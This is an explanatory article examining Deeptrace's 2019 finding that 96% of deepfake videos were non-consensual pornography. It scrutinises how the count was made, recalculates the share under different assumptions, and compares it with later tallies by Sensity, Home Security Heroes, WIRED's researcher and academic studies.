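# The 2019 Deeptrace finding that 96% of deepfake videos were pornography

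## What Deeptrace reported in 2019

In June and July 2019 the Amsterdam company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos on the English-speaking internet and classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. A deepfake is a video, image or recording made or altered with machine learning so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. Deeptrace counted only videos. It published the result on 7 October 2019 in *The State of Deepfakes*, a report by Henry Ajder, Giorgio Patrini, Francesco Cavalli and Laurence Cullen.

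### Where deepfakes came from

The word "deepfake" combines "fake" with "deep learning", the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. It began as a username on the discussion site Reddit, where a user called "deepfakes" opened a forum of the same name on 2 November 2017 for people who wanted to put the faces of famous women into pornographic videos. They used face-swapping, in which a program trains on many pictures of one person until it can generate that person's face at many angles and with many expressions. The program then lays the generated face over somebody else's in existing footage, frame by frame.

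The forum lasted three months. In December 2017 Motherboard, VICE's technology site, ran the first in-depth article about it. By mid-January, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, forum members had built an easy-to-use application for running the algorithm. Reddit removed the forum on 7 February 2018. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind synthetic sexual images, reports that many members then moved to a new website that served as both a library of deepfake pornography and a meeting place for its makers. Among the dedicated sites Deeptrace later checked (sites that host only, or almost only, deepfake pornography), the earliest web address was registered in February 2018, the month of the ban.

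By 2019 the public debate about deepfakes was mostly about uses other than pornography. On 13 June Adam Schiff, who chaired the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives, opened a hearing on deepfakes with a statement that recalled the Russian hacking of the 2016 election and did not mention pornography. Schiff (2019), in *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and “Deepfakes”*, warned that the technology could disrupt a presidential campaign, and asked members to imagine a hostile state faking a video of a candidate taking a bribe. He presented four demonstrations: a journalist's cloned voice, a system for steering another person's head movements, a senator's face on a comedian's body, and portraits of people who do not exist.

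Schiff didn't have a political deepfake to point to either. His example of viral deception was a clip of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, which somebody had slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words. Schiff acknowledged that this was a shallowfake, which is media that someone has altered with ordinary editing tools, or shown out of context, without using machine learning.

News coverage did discuss pornography. Gosse and Burkell, two media scholars at Western University in Canada, analysed articles about deepfakes and found four objections to the videos: they were too easy to make and spread, they created false beliefs, they undermined politics, and they were sexual content made without consent. But nobody had published a breakdown of what the videos contained.

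### The company behind the count

Before co-founding Deeptrace in 2018, Patrini was a postdoctoral researcher in Amsterdam working on generative models, the family of systems that produces deepfakes. Patrini ran the company, a detection business later renamed Sensity, as chief executive and chief scientist. The Google News Initiative's *Deeptrace (Round 6)*, a short project description, compares its product to antivirus software, with customers able to send in a video and have it scanned for malicious alterations.

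Deeptrace, the source of the best-known count of deepfakes, also sold protection against them. The BBC's *Deepfake videos 'double in nine months'* noted that it could be in the company's interest to hype the threat. That is a good reason to examine the method closely, but it does not show that the count is wrong. A large and fast-growing total helps to sell detection software, though it is less clear that the 96% figure does. Deeptrace marketed itself to organisations worried about fraud and disinformation, while that figure drew attention to individual women, who, as the BBC also observed, were unlikely to be able to afford specialists.

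### The findings

Deeptrace first counted deepfake videos in December 2018 and found 7,964, using what Quartz described as roughly the same sources. The new total was 84% higher, which Ajder and colleagues overstate somewhat as "almost 100%". The increase is in the number of videos Deeptrace found, and the number that existed may have grown faster or more slowly.

Of the 14,678 videos Deeptrace found, 13,254 were on sites dedicated to deepfake pornography and 802 were on mainstream pornography sites. Together these 14,056 videos made up 95.8% of the total, which rounds to 96%. The other 622 videos included satire, film parodies and videos of politicians.

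The pornography was also concentrated on a few sites. CNN reported that there were only nine dedicated sites, which means they held about 90% of all the deepfake videos counted. Eight of the ten most popular mainstream pornography sites also hosted some, but comparatively few. The four largest dedicated sites had 134,364,438 views, and all nine carried advertising. Ajder told Adrian Croft of Fortune, for *From Porn to Scams, Deepfakes Are Becoming a Big Racket* (2019), that this financial incentive was a sign the sites would not disappear soon.

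Deeptrace then examined who appeared in the videos, using only part of its collection. Patrini told VICE that the analysis covered 7,144 videos from five dedicated sites (about half of the pornographic videos in the count) and fewer than 500 videos from 14 YouTube channels that published non-pornographic deepfakes.

| Subjects | Five dedicated pornography sites (7,144 videos) | 14 YouTube channels (under 500 videos) |
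|---|---|---|
| Women | 100% | 39% |
| Men | 0% | 61% |
| American | 41% | 73% |
| South Korean | 25% | 2% |
| Entertainment | 99% | 81% |
| News and media | 1% | 5% |
| Politicians | 0% | 12% |
| Business owners | 0% | 2% |

The first row is the starkest result in the report. "We didn't find a single deepfake pornographic video of a man," Ajder told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. The report makes a broader claim, that deepfake pornography exclusively targets women. Half of one collection can establish that men were, at most, very rare on the largest sites, but not that all deepfake pornography everywhere targets women.

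A quarter of the subjects were South Korean, most visibly K-pop singers, even though Deeptrace had searched only English-language sources. Ajder told Quartz that the team had known these singers were frequent targets but had not expected so many videos or views. Deeptrace also ranked the ten women who appeared most often, giving their nationalities and professions but not their names. A British actress came first, with 257 videos, followed by two South Korean singers. The tenth woman appeared in 103 videos.

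Politicians made up 12% of the subjects on the YouTube channels, or fewer than 60 of fewer than 500 videos. Deeptrace's political examples from this period include open satire, such as a fake Barack Obama warning viewers about fake videos. If the sub-sample is representative, very few of the videos Deeptrace counted were of the kind that had concerned Schiff's committee.

One reason may be that most deepfakes in 2019 were not very convincing. Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics researcher then at the State University of New York at Buffalo, told IEEE Spectrum that nearly all deepfakes in circulation were face swaps, and that this limited the damage somewhat. A fake video of a politician taking a bribe has to fool people before it can swing an election, but a pornographic deepfake may still humiliate the woman whose face it uses even if every viewer knows it is fake. Danielle Citron, a law professor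 whom Ajder and colleagues quote, described the effect of deepfake pornography on women as "terrifying, embarrassing, demeaning, and silencing".

### Cheaper tools and two political crises

Deeptrace also argued that deepfakes were becoming a commodity. It found 20 online communities for making them. The 13 that disclosed their membership had 95,791 members, though some people were probably counted more than once. Businesses had begun selling custom videos for as little as $2.99. One business asked for 250 photographs of the target and two days of processing.

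The main case study is DeepNude, a program that generated nude images of women from clothed photographs. Its makers had trained it only on pictures of women, and it did not work on men. They released it on 23 June 2019. The free version stamped a large watermark on each image, and a $50 licence shrank it. Four days later Motherboard published a critical article. The publicity brought so many visitors that the servers failed within a day. The makers withdrew the program, saying that the world was not ready for it, but copies were already circulating. In July they put the business up for sale at $30,000, and an anonymous buyer bought it.

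Ajder and colleagues present DeepNude as a sign of where things were heading, and a comparison with face-swapping supports their view. Face-swapping required hundreds of pictures and some technical patience, so it was easier to target people who had been photographed a lot. DeepNude needed one photograph and 30 seconds, so anyone with a picture online was a possible target. Deeptrace's count of 14,678 videos also excluded DeepNude's output, which consisted of still images.

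Another chapter, on politics and fraud, covers shallowfakes, fake LinkedIn profiles with computer-generated faces, and a British energy firm that lost $243,000 to a caller who allegedly used a synthetic copy of an executive's voice. No recording has emerged to confirm that the voice was synthetic. The chapter's two most prominent cases come from Gabon and Malaysia.

Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had been out of public view for months when his government released a video of him giving a New Year's address, in which he looked odd. Many people on social media, including the politician Bruno Moubamba, said the video was a deepfake that hid the president's illness or death. A week later, members of the military attempted a coup and cited his appearance in the video as proof that something was wrong. Forensic analysts afterwards found no sign of manipulation. The government said Bongo had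 suffered a severe stroke.

In June 2019, a sex tape surfaced in Malaysia that allegedly showed a government minister with a male aide to one of his rivals. Sex between men is illegal there. The aide said the tape was real, and the police arrested him. The minister and his supporters, including the prime minister, said it was a deepfake meant to ruin him. International experts found no trace of manipulation.

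Deeptrace, which had given technical advice on both cases, drew two different lessons from them. In the foreword, Patrini calls them perhaps the most powerful indications of how deepfakes "are already destabilizing political processes". The report's conclusions are more careful and blame awareness of deepfakes alone. That fits the facts much better, because nobody showed that either video was a deepfake. The damage came from the suspicion that they might be. In June, Schiff had described a similar problem called the "liar's dividend". Once people know that video can be faked, a dishonest person can dismiss a real recording as a forgery. The Gabon case shows that sincere doubt can also do harm.

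### The press in October 2019

Several news outlets contrasted the public debate with Deeptrace's data. VICE opened by saying that media, politicians and technologists were panicking over elections while "the vast, vast majority" of deepfakes were pornographic. CNN concluded that pornography was the more immediate issue, and the BBC concluded that the real danger for now was revenge porn and cyber-bullying. Ajder encouraged this reading, complaining to the BBC that the debate was all about politics and fraud and that people were forgetting that deepfakes were already harming a lot of women.

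Other articles kept the earlier focus on threats to politics and business. Croft's article for Fortune gave the 96% figure early on, but it mentioned business leaders and lawmakers in its headline and spent most of its length on scams, smear campaigns and the coming presidential election. DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* (2019) led with "real-world political crises". Rappler's headline, *Porn, politics are key targets in 'deepfakes'* (2019), paired the two as if they were of similar size.

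News coverage on the first day contained small errors. The BBC and Quartz misprinted the total as 14,698. The BBC also gave the time between the two counts as nine months instead of seven, and The Next Web (2019) reported the 84% rise as 100%. DW misidentified Moubamba as the president of Gabon. Americans outnumbered every other nationality on the pornography sites, but Dazed, a fashion and culture magazine, wrote that British actresses were targeted the most, apparently because the woman at the top of Deeptrace's list of ten was British. CNN and IEEE Spectrum applied the 100% figure for women to all the pornography Deeptrace had found, but that figure came only from the 7,144 videos on five sites.

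None of these slips changes the overall picture, and few of the first reports questioned the 96% itself. IEEE Spectrum came closest to questioning it. The magazine called the work the first major audit of deepfakes on the open web and asked outside researchers for their views. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, said that little in it would surprise experts but that there was real value in surveying what was out there. Lyu and Siddharth Garg of New York University thought it was a good start. Both wanted the next count to be done by a university and peer reviewed, and Lyu suggested that the National Science Foundation, the US government's funder of basic research, should pay for it.

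## How the 96% was calculated and what it leaves out

In an appendix to their report, Ajder and colleagues explain how they collected the videos, using a different method for each kind of website. Most of the doubts about the 96% figure come from those differences.

### How Deeptrace found the videos

To find dedicated sites, the team searched Google for "deepfake porn portal" and "deepfake porn website". It also followed links from deepfake forums to sites that Google had not indexed. Some videos on two of the nine sites it found may have been shallowfakes. Neither site explained how its videos were made, and one hid part of its content behind a paywall, so the team counted all the videos on both.

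For mainstream pornography, the team used a ranking of the ten most visited sites, entered "deepfake(s)" in each site's search box and recorded the number of videos returned. One site had blocked the word, but a manual search still found several deepfakes there. The total was 802 videos.

The team counted non-pornographic deepfakes on YouTube, Vimeo, LiveLeak and Dailymotion. A YouTube search for "deepfake" returned many videos that only discussed deepfakes, so the team counted only videos from YouTube channels that published mostly or only deepfakes. On the other three platforms, which had far fewer deepfakes, it searched by keyword and checked each video by hand. It skipped Reddit because almost all the deepfakes there were hosted on YouTube.

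The team then identified the people in the videos on the YouTube channels and on the five largest dedicated sites left after it set aside the two with possible shallowfakes. Some web pages gave the person's name in their code. Many gave it only within a title, so the team extracted it with spaCy, a free software library that finds names in text, and corrected the results by hand. It looked up each person's gender, nationality and profession in Wikidata, a public database of facts about well-known people and things.

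The team seems to have classified the 14,678 videos as pornographic or non-pornographic based on where it found them. The appendix doesn't describe anyone watching the videos to sort them. This is a sensible shortcut, since a site that exists to host deepfake pornography contains little else. But it means the 96% compares the results of two searches that worked in different ways.

### Testing the percentage

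Only 622 of the 14,678 videos were counted as non-pornographic, so missing one non-pornographic video would change the percentage about 23 times as much as missing one pornographic video (14,056 divided by 622 is 22.6).

Missed videos would make the 96% figure wrong only if Deeptrace's search found a larger fraction of pornographic deepfakes than of non-pornographic ones, or the reverse. Suppose Deeptrace found every pornographic deepfake but only 40% of the others, missing about 940. The true share of pornography would then be 90%. For the true share to be 50%, Deeptrace would have to have missed about 13,400 non-pornographic videos, or more than 95% of all that existed.

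Errors in the count of pornographic videos change the share less. Dropping all 802 keyword hits lowers it only to 95.5%. Those hits are open to question because Deeptrace rejected the same kind of search on YouTube as inflated, and the appendix mentions no manual check of the hits on pornography sites. The appendix also describes no step for removing copies of a video that appeared on several sites, but the share would still be 92% if Deeptrace had counted every pornographic video twice.

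The possible shallowfakes affect the total more than the share of pornography. If the 7,144 videos in the gender analysis were everything on its five sites, the other four dedicated sites held the remaining 6,110 of 13,254. Two of those four were smaller than any of the five, so together they held at most about 2,860. The other two, which are the sites with possible shallowfakes, must then have held at least 3,250 videos, more than a fifth of everything Deeptrace counted. Ajder and colleagues say only that "some" of these were possibly shallowfakes. Excluding all four sites to be safe would reduce the total from 14,678 to 8,568, but the share of pornography would fall only to 92.7%.

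A better test is another study's count of non-pornographic deepfakes. For *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021), Pu, Bhattacharya and colleagues searched for deepfakes in February 2020, excluding pornography. They went through ten pages of YouTube results for each search term, followed YouTube's recommendations to related channels, collected links from two Reddit forums and checked the videos by hand. They found 1,062 face-swap videos on 80 YouTube channels and another 807 on Bilibili, a Chinese video site.

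If we replace Deeptrace's figure of 622 with Pu and colleagues' YouTube figure, the share of pornography falls to 93%, or to 88% with Bilibili included. Both shares are probably too low for July 2019, because the non-pornographic count includes seven more months of uploads than the pornographic count. All the Bilibili videos came from Zao, a face-swapping app that went viral in China in September 2019, after Deeptrace had finished counting. Pu and colleagues' data also support Deeptrace's decision to skip Reddit. Of the 1,491 links they collected there, 1,341 led to YouTube, and the rest led to copies of videos they already had.

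The table gathers these recalculations. Only the first row reflects what Deeptrace published.

| Change to the count | Pornographic share |
|---|---|
| None | 95.8% |
| Drop the 802 videos on mainstream pornography sites | 95.5% |
| Replace the 622 with the YouTube count by Pu and colleagues | 93.0% |
| Drop the four dedicated sites outside the gender analysis | 92.7% |
| Assume Deeptrace counted every pornographic video twice | 91.9% |
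| Add 940 missed non-pornographic videos | 90.0% |
| Replace the 622 with the YouTube and Bilibili counts | 88.3% |
| Add 13,434 missed non-pornographic videos | 50.0% |

### Where Deeptrace did not look

A count's sampling frame is the list of places in which it looks, and it cannot include anything outside that list. Deeptrace did not look for videos on Facebook, Twitter, Instagram, TikTok or any private messaging service. (Telegram does appear in the appendix, but only as a place to look for communities of deepfake makers.)

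The missing social networks probably held mostly non-pornographic deepfakes, at least where the rules banned nudity. Öhman (2025), in *Who Are the Targets of Deepfakes?*, searched TikTok and YouTube in 2023 and found 722 deepfakes of real people on TikTok but only 137 on YouTube. YouTube's search results were less complete, and the 2023 figures don't show how many deepfakes TikTok had in 2019, but a count that includes YouTube and leaves out TikTok could still miss many. About half of the 465 YouTube results were commentary or tutorials, which supports Deeptrace's view that a keyword count there would have been inflated.

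Counting deepfakes shared through private messaging would probably raise the percentage. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, describes a 2024 wave of sexual deepfakes that involved more than 500 South Korean schools and thousands of victims. The images and videos spread mainly through encrypted messaging. Nobody knows how much of this was happening in 2019.

Deeptrace searched only in English, which left another gap. The effect may be limited. *Analyzing the Commoditization of Deepfakes*, in the NYU Journal of Legislation & Public Policy, points out that most other languages have no equivalent of the word "deepfake", so an English search can pick up some foreign material. On Bilibili, however, the search terms that Pu and colleagues had used for YouTube brought up mostly irrelevant videos or ones they already had, so they had to search for "zao" instead. *Towards Understanding of Deepfake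 Videos in the Wild* (2023), which used a wider search, draws on 2,000 deepfakes from four platforms, covering four languages and 21 countries.

Ajder told IEEE Spectrum that the team had largely skipped the dark web, the part of the internet that people can reach only with special software, because it was hard to search. That omission may not matter much. The research in NYU Journal of Legislation & Public Policy covered more than 200 marketplaces, forums and channels and found only one notable dark-web seller of deepfakes. But it looked at sales, and people may also share videos on the dark web for free.

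A more serious limit is that Deeptrace's method could find only videos that somebody had presented as deepfakes, by labelling them or by posting them on a site or channel known for them. Searching every platform wouldn't have fixed this. CNN Business' *The number of deepfake videos online is spiking. Most are porn* observed that creators don't always present their videos this way. Somebody who wants to deceive voters has a strong reason not to. We can conclude from the 96% that openly fake political videos were rare compared with openly fake pornography, but we can't tell from it how many political deepfakes were passing as real, which were the ones that worried Schiff's committee.

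Deeptrace also left out still images, and by 2019 there may already have been more of these than videos. The makers of DeepNude claimed 95,464 active users in June of that year. If each of them made a single picture, the pictures would outnumber Deeptrace's videos by more than six to one. Image generators have since become much more common. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identifies almost 35,000 downloadable models for producing images of particular people, with nearly 15 million downloads between them. (Of the 2,000 or so models examined in detail, 96% targeted women. The match with Deeptrace's number is a coincidence.)

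Finally, the percentage counts every video equally, regardless of how many people watched it. Deeptrace published total views for four pornography sites but not for the YouTube channels, so nobody can calculate pornography's share of views. That share might be quite different from 96%, since the TikTok and YouTube videos in Öhman's sample had just over a billion views.

### Consent and gender

People who cite the 96% often combine the claims that most deepfake videos are pornographic, that the pornography is non-consensual, and that it targets only women. The recalculations above support the first claim, but only for the videos Deeptrace could find. Patrini's foreword, however, gives 96% as a share of all deepfake videos online.

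The appendix describes no check for consent. The chart that shows the 96% divides the videos only into pornographic and non-pornographic, and the word "non-consensual" comes from the foreword. It is a very reasonable inference, because the videos that Deeptrace analysed used the faces of actresses and singers, and it is hard to believe that more than a handful had agreed. But if a few videos did have their subjects' consent, the count includes them.

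Each face-swap also involves a second person, whose body appears in the original footage. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that sex workers whose bodies appear without their consent are harmed too, but leaves them to future research. Deeptrace's figures on gender, nationality and profession cover only the people whose names it found, so they also omit these performers.

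The claim that the videos showed only women needs the most care, because the 7,144 videos came from five large sites that may have served much the same audience. Finding no men among them would put the true share of men in all deepfake pornography below about 0.04%, at the usual 95% level of confidence, only if the videos were a random sample. IEEE Spectrum suggested that users of the forums around these sites, such as those on 8chan and Voat, might not have welcomed requests for videos of men. A smaller site for deepfakes of men could easily have fallen outside the top five.

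Öhman calls Deeptrace's design "questionable" and objects particularly to its use of software to extract names from text. In his own collection, many videos named nobody, some named people who weren't in them to attract viewers, and others named a fictional character instead of the actor. His examples come from YouTube and TikTok, and titles on a pornography site may be more reliable, since visitors search there for particular women. Deeptrace also corrected its results by hand, but it didn't give an error rate or say how many of the names it found had a match in Wikidata.

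Wikidata also introduces bias because it covers well-known people. A private woman would usually have no entry, or the search might match her to a famous person with a similar name. Private women were already targets in 2019. On one deepfake forum, Quartz saw one user offer to pay for a video of "a woman friend of mine" and another ask for one of his high-school sweetheart. The use of Wikidata may therefore account for part of Deeptrace's finding that 99% of the subjects worked in entertainment.

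Han and colleagues manually researched the 1,942 people who appeared most often on MrDeepFakes, the largest open site of its kind, in late 2023, and found that 95.3% were women. They also found that 271 people, or 14%, fell far below the site's own threshold for celebrities, which for Instagram was 100,000 followers. They could find no online presence for 29 of them. The site had grown enormously by then, so some of the difference from Deeptrace's 100% women may reflect a real change since 2019, but "overwhelmingly women" is still a safer description than "exclusively women".

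### The withheld names

Deeptrace did not publish the names or addresses of the dedicated sites. Ajder and colleagues explain that naming them would have publicised services that were legally ambiguous or plainly unethical, and Patrini told CNN Business that he didn't want to give the sites more attention. This is a good reason, especially since a critical article had already publicised DeepNude.

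But withholding the list also means that nobody outside the company can repeat the count. The appendix names the ranking used to list mainstream pornography sites, so an outsider could have repeated that search at the time, but it found only 802 of the videos. Pu and colleagues put their data online, as did Öhman, which was easier for them because they had avoided pornography. Deeptrace could perhaps have shown its list to outside researchers in confidence, though the appendix mentions no such arrangement.

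Two of the experts IEEE Spectrum consulted still considered the audit useful. Lyu said it gave lawmakers the facts in one place, even if researchers already knew many of them. Garg said that anyone who wants to inform policymakers needs to know what people are using deepfakes for. Both wanted the next count to be peer reviewed, which would have helped with the problem of secrecy, since reviewers can question a method and ask to see sources withheld from the public.

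Garg later took part in a university study by Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* examined the original Reddit forum and MrDeepFakes, which opened eight days after Reddit closed the forum. According to NYU Tandon's *Studying the online deepfake community*, the content that members made or requested was mainly non-consensual pornography, which agrees with Deeptrace's finding. But politicians, business leaders, religious figures and news anchors made up 22.3% of the listings for facesets, the collections of pictures that makers use to train their software. The study did not try to count deepfakes across the web, so it could not show how many of those facesets were used to make videos.

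## Later counts of deepfake videos, 2020 to 2023

### Sensity's updates

Deeptrace kept counting deepfake videos after it changed its name to Sensity. In June 2020 it found 49,081, more than three times its 2019 total. *Deepfake pornography as a male gaze on fan culture* (2022) cites Ajder's post on the count, *Deepfake Threat Intelligence*. According to The Hindu, the number had doubled since January, and Americans and Britons made up about 61% of the targets.

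The Hindu also reported that about 95% of the videos Sensity had found since July 2019 targeted people in film, fashion, sport and the media. This figure describes the targets' professions, so it is not an update of the 96% figure. The newspaper gave no new share for pornography, and its examples were mostly harmless, such as Will Smith's face in a scene from *The Matrix*.

Walter's Discover magazine article *Deepfakes* quotes Patrini's estimate that "maybe 99 percent, or even more" of the videos were face swaps. Patrini had also noticed that makers were turning to people popular on YouTube, Instagram and Twitch, whereas a year earlier most targets had been established celebrities.

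By December 2020 the total had reached 85,047. Sensity said the number of fake videos had been "roughly doubling every six months" since 2018, but its own totals imply a slightly slower pace. *Deepfake*, a scholarly review, puts the rise between December 2018 and December 2020 at 968%, which works out to one doubling every seven months.

Even that pace is probably unreliable, because Sensity probably didn't keep looking in the same places. The 2019 count covered 23 sites and platforms, while its detection platform now monitored over 500 sources. Sensity doesn't define "source", which could mean a whole website or a single channel, but some of the new videos may have been old ones in places it had only just started to check. It also chose sources likely to contain malicious deepfakes. Such a list will include many pornography sites and few comedy channels, so it will tend to produce a high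 pornographic share.

The estimate usually attributed to Sensity for this period is that 90% to 95% of deepfake videos were pornographic. New Zealand's Classification Office, the government body that classifies films and publications, applies that range to the roughly 85,000 videos online at the end of 2020. It cites Deeptrace's 2019 report, a February 2021 article by Karen Hao in MIT Technology Review and an article in Vogue. The 2019 report is too early to support a figure for 2020, so the range rests on the two magazine articles. Sensity's own page gives a total of 85,047 videos but no breakdown.

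The Classification Office adds that "about 90% featured women", which could mean 90% of all the videos or 90% of the pornography. If it means all the videos, nearly all the pornography could still have been of women. If it means only the pornography, up to a tenth of that was of men, which would be a big change from 2019, when Deeptrace found that all of it was of women.

Sensity's other major finding of 2020 came from investigating a bot on the messaging service Telegram that turned ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes. Sensity's video totals did not include these still images. The Classification Office reports that people had used the bot on more than 680,000 women, and that fake nudes of about 104,852 women had been shared publicly by 2020, a number larger than Sensity's count of videos.

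### The estimate of 145,277

Another estimate for June 2020 was almost three times Sensity's. *How to tell reality from a deepfake?*, a 2021 World Economic Forum article by Letzing, cited "one startup" for a rise in the number of deepfake videos from 14,678 in 2019 to 145,277 in June 2020. The article did not name the startup or describe its method.

It was probably Sentinel, an Estonian deepfake-detection company that competed with Sensity, though the evidence is indirect. Letzing gave the annual growth rate as about 900%. *How the Estonian company Sentinel is fighting a war of AI-s*, a profile by the country's investment agency, Invest in Estonia, also puts the growth since 2019 at 900% and adds that the number of deepfakes had passed 100 million. But a 900% rise from 14,678 gives only about 147,000, so the 100 million must include something other than the videos Deeptrace was counting,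 perhaps images or clips made with phone apps.

The 900% increase compares Sentinel's total with Deeptrace's starting figure of 14,678. Sensity's own totals rose by only 234% over the same eleven months. If Sentinel searched more widely than Deeptrace, much of the apparent growth came from the wider search.

Without a published method, nobody outside the startup can say where the other 96,000 videos came from. It may have searched social networks, searched in more languages, counted copies, or extrapolated from a sample. The gap matters for the 96% figure because there is no figure for the pornographic share of the larger total. If all of Sensity's 49,081 videos were pornographic and all the extra ones were harmless clips from social networks, pornography would make up 34% of the startup's total. There is no evidence for this split, but it shows how much the share could depend on where a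 company looks.

### The Home Security Heroes report

Home Security Heroes, not Deeptrace, published *2023 State of Deepfakes* (2023). A reader could easily take it for a sequel to Deeptrace's report, because the titles are nearly the same and its introduction describes it as part of "an ongoing series". Hurst (2023), in *Generative AI fueling spread of deepfake pornography across the internet*, described Home Security Heroes as a website that aims to protect people from online identity fraud. FactCheckNI, a fact-checking organisation in Northern Ireland, calls it a cybersecurity firm and uses its later name, Security Hero.

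The report gives a total of 95,820 deepfake videos online in 2023, 550% more than in 2019. By its count, 98% of them were pornography, and 99% of the people targeted in that pornography were women. Dedicated sites hosted 90% of the pornography and mainstream pornography sites the other 10%. One in three deepfake tools let users make pornography. A user with one clear picture of a face could make a one-minute pornographic video in under 25 minutes, at no cost.

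Home Security Heroes also surveyed American men and found that 48% had seen deepfake pornography at least once, and that 74% of those who used it did not feel guilty about it. Neither percentage measures how many videos exist. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a study of public exposure to deepfakes in the UK, repeats the finding about guilt. It also notes that there is little primary academic research on how often people come across different types of deepfakes, which may be why researchers cite a survey by an identity-fraud website.

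According to the report's introduction, the analysis involved 95,820 videos, 85 dedicated channels and more than 100 websites. The introduction calls the analysis "comprehensive" but doesn't explain how the videos were found, sorted or deduplicated. There seems to be no public methodology page that explains this either. FactCheckNI describes the method as similar to Deeptrace's. If so, the 98% figure probably has the same weaknesses as the 96% figure, and outsiders have much less information to test it with.

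The 550% figure is easier to trace. Home Security Heroes' total of 95,820 is 6.53 times Deeptrace's 14,678, a rise of 553%. Like the 900% figure, it compares counts from two different publishers. Home Security Heroes' total was only 13% higher than the 85,047 Sensity had counted more than two years earlier, in December 2020.

That comparison also shows why the 95,820 count is inconsistent with Sensity's growth rate. *AI-driven disinformation*, a policy paper, combines them in one sentence, citing 95,820 videos, a 550% increase since 2019 and a doubling "approximately every six months". But doubling every six months for four years from mid-2019 would have multiplied Deeptrace's total by 256, to almost 3.8 million.

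### The missing non-pornographic videos

If 98% of 95,820 videos were pornographic, only about 1,900 deepfake videos on the whole web were not. Because the 98% may be rounded, the number could be anywhere from about 1,400 to 2,400.

Home Security Heroes' figure for non-pornographic deepfakes is far too low. By February 2020, Pu and colleagues had found 1,869 non-pornographic face swaps on YouTube and Bilibili alone. They also found that uploads to YouTube had jumped at the beginning of 2019, when two free face-swapping programs became popular, and had grown steadily since. If 90% to 95% of the videos in Sensity's count at the end of 2020 were pornographic, between 4,250 and 8,500 were not. Home Security Heroes could be right about the whole web only if most of those had disappeared while the tools for making more were getting cheaper.

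Counts of political deepfakes support the same conclusion. *Towards Understanding of Deepfake Videos in the Wild* identified 428 of them on the four platforms it covered, about 300 of which targeted presidents, prime ministers and kings. Four dated from 2018 and 123 from 2022. These videos alone would be more than a fifth of the 1,900.

More likely, the 1,900 videos came mostly from the 85 channels. Home Security Heroes may have counted only specialist channels, as Deeptrace did on YouTube. That would mean about 23 videos per channel, which is plausible, since Pu and colleagues found an average of 13 on YouTube. In that case, the 98% figure leaves out non-pornographic deepfakes that people posted elsewhere. For the first few thousand missed videos, each thousand would lower the share by about one percentage point.

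### Two counts of pornography sites

Two other measurements from 2023 covered only sites that hosted deepfake pornography. An independent researcher who requested anonymity scraped 35 such sites, some of which also hosted ordinary pornography, and gave the results to WIRED. The magazine's *Deepfake Porn Is Out of Control* (2023) reported that people had uploaded at least 244,625 deepfake videos to these sites in seven years. They uploaded 113,000 of these in the first nine months of 2023, compared with 73,000 in all of 2022.

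This is very hard to reconcile with Home Security Heroes' total of 95,820 videos for the entire web. The two largest sites held 44,000 videos each and five others held more than 10,000 each, so these seven sites alone had at least 138,000. An earlier counting date would not explain the difference, because users had uploaded about 131,600 of the 244,625 videos before 2023. Duplicates might explain it if Home Security Heroes removed copies and the researcher did not, but each video would have to appear about 2.6 times on average across the 35 sites.

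The researcher's figures also fit poorly with Sensity's. Only about 58,600 of the researcher's videos dated from before 2022, but Sensity's total and the 90% to 95% range imply at least 76,500 pornographic videos by the end of 2020. Sensity may have looked at sites outside the researcher's 35, or many old videos may have gone offline before the scrape. If older videos were missing from the scrape, the growth in uploads would look steeper than it was.

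WIRED reported that the count excluded videos on social media, privately shared videos, and manipulated photographs. The researcher identified another 300 general pornography sites that carried some deepfakes. One website for photographs claimed to have "undressed" people in 350,000 photographs, more than the total number of videos on the 35 sites.

Han and colleagues explained their method in much more detail. In October and November 2023, they crawled MrDeepFakes. Their software went through every page of the site's video listings, then collected each video's title, viewing figures and the names of the people shown. They did not download the videos, and they checked a tenth of the data by hand. The site closed in 2025, and *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examines its removal.

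Han and colleagues found 42,986 videos from 1,880 uploaders, with more than 1.5 billion views. (One of the two largest sites in WIRED's count, with 44,000 videos, may well have been MrDeepFakes.) More than 90% of the videos named the people in them, 3,803 in all. The 1,942 people who appeared most often, 95.3% of them women, accounted for over 95% of the videos. Each of the top ten appeared in 400 to 900 videos, while over 40% of those named appeared in only one. Two users alone posted more than 300 videos of 38 new targets, Guatemalan newscasters who mostly had few followers online.

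These results also conflict with the viewing figure in the Home Security Heroes report. According to Hurst, the report counted more than 303 million views across the ten largest dedicated sites, but MrDeepFakes alone had five times that many. Both counts date from the same year, so growth is unlikely to explain the gap. Home Security Heroes may have left out the largest site, used old viewing figures or measured views differently.

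The other problem is that Home Security Heroes' figures on nationality differ from those for MrDeepFakes. Home Security Heroes found that most of the pornographic videos showed South Korean women, and three of the four members of the K-pop group Blackpink were among its ten most targeted people. On MrDeepFakes, only about 18% of the videos were in the "Korean" category. Of the people Han and colleagues researched, just over a third were American and 11% were Korean. Home Security Heroes may have drawn more heavily on sites that specialised in K-pop. If so, its collection was not typical of the largest site. Without a list of the sites it used, readers cannot tell what the collection represents.

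### Why the totals do not agree

The table sets the counts beside Deeptrace's original.

| Count | Where it looked | Videos | Pornographic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeptrace, June and July 2019 | 9 dedicated sites, 10 mainstream pornography sites, 4 video platforms | 14,678 | 96% |
| Sensity, June 2020 | No list published | 49,081 | None published with the total |
| Startup, probably Sentinel, June 2020 | Unknown | 145,277 | Unknown |
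| Sensity, December 2020 | Over 500 monitored sources | 85,047 | 90% to 95%, according to later accounts |
| Home Security Heroes, 2023 | 85 channels and over 100 websites | 95,820 | 98% |
| Researcher for WIRED, 2023 | 35 sites with deepfake pornography | 244,625 | Not measurable |
| Han and colleagues, October and November 2023 | MrDeepFakes only | 42,986 | Not measurable |

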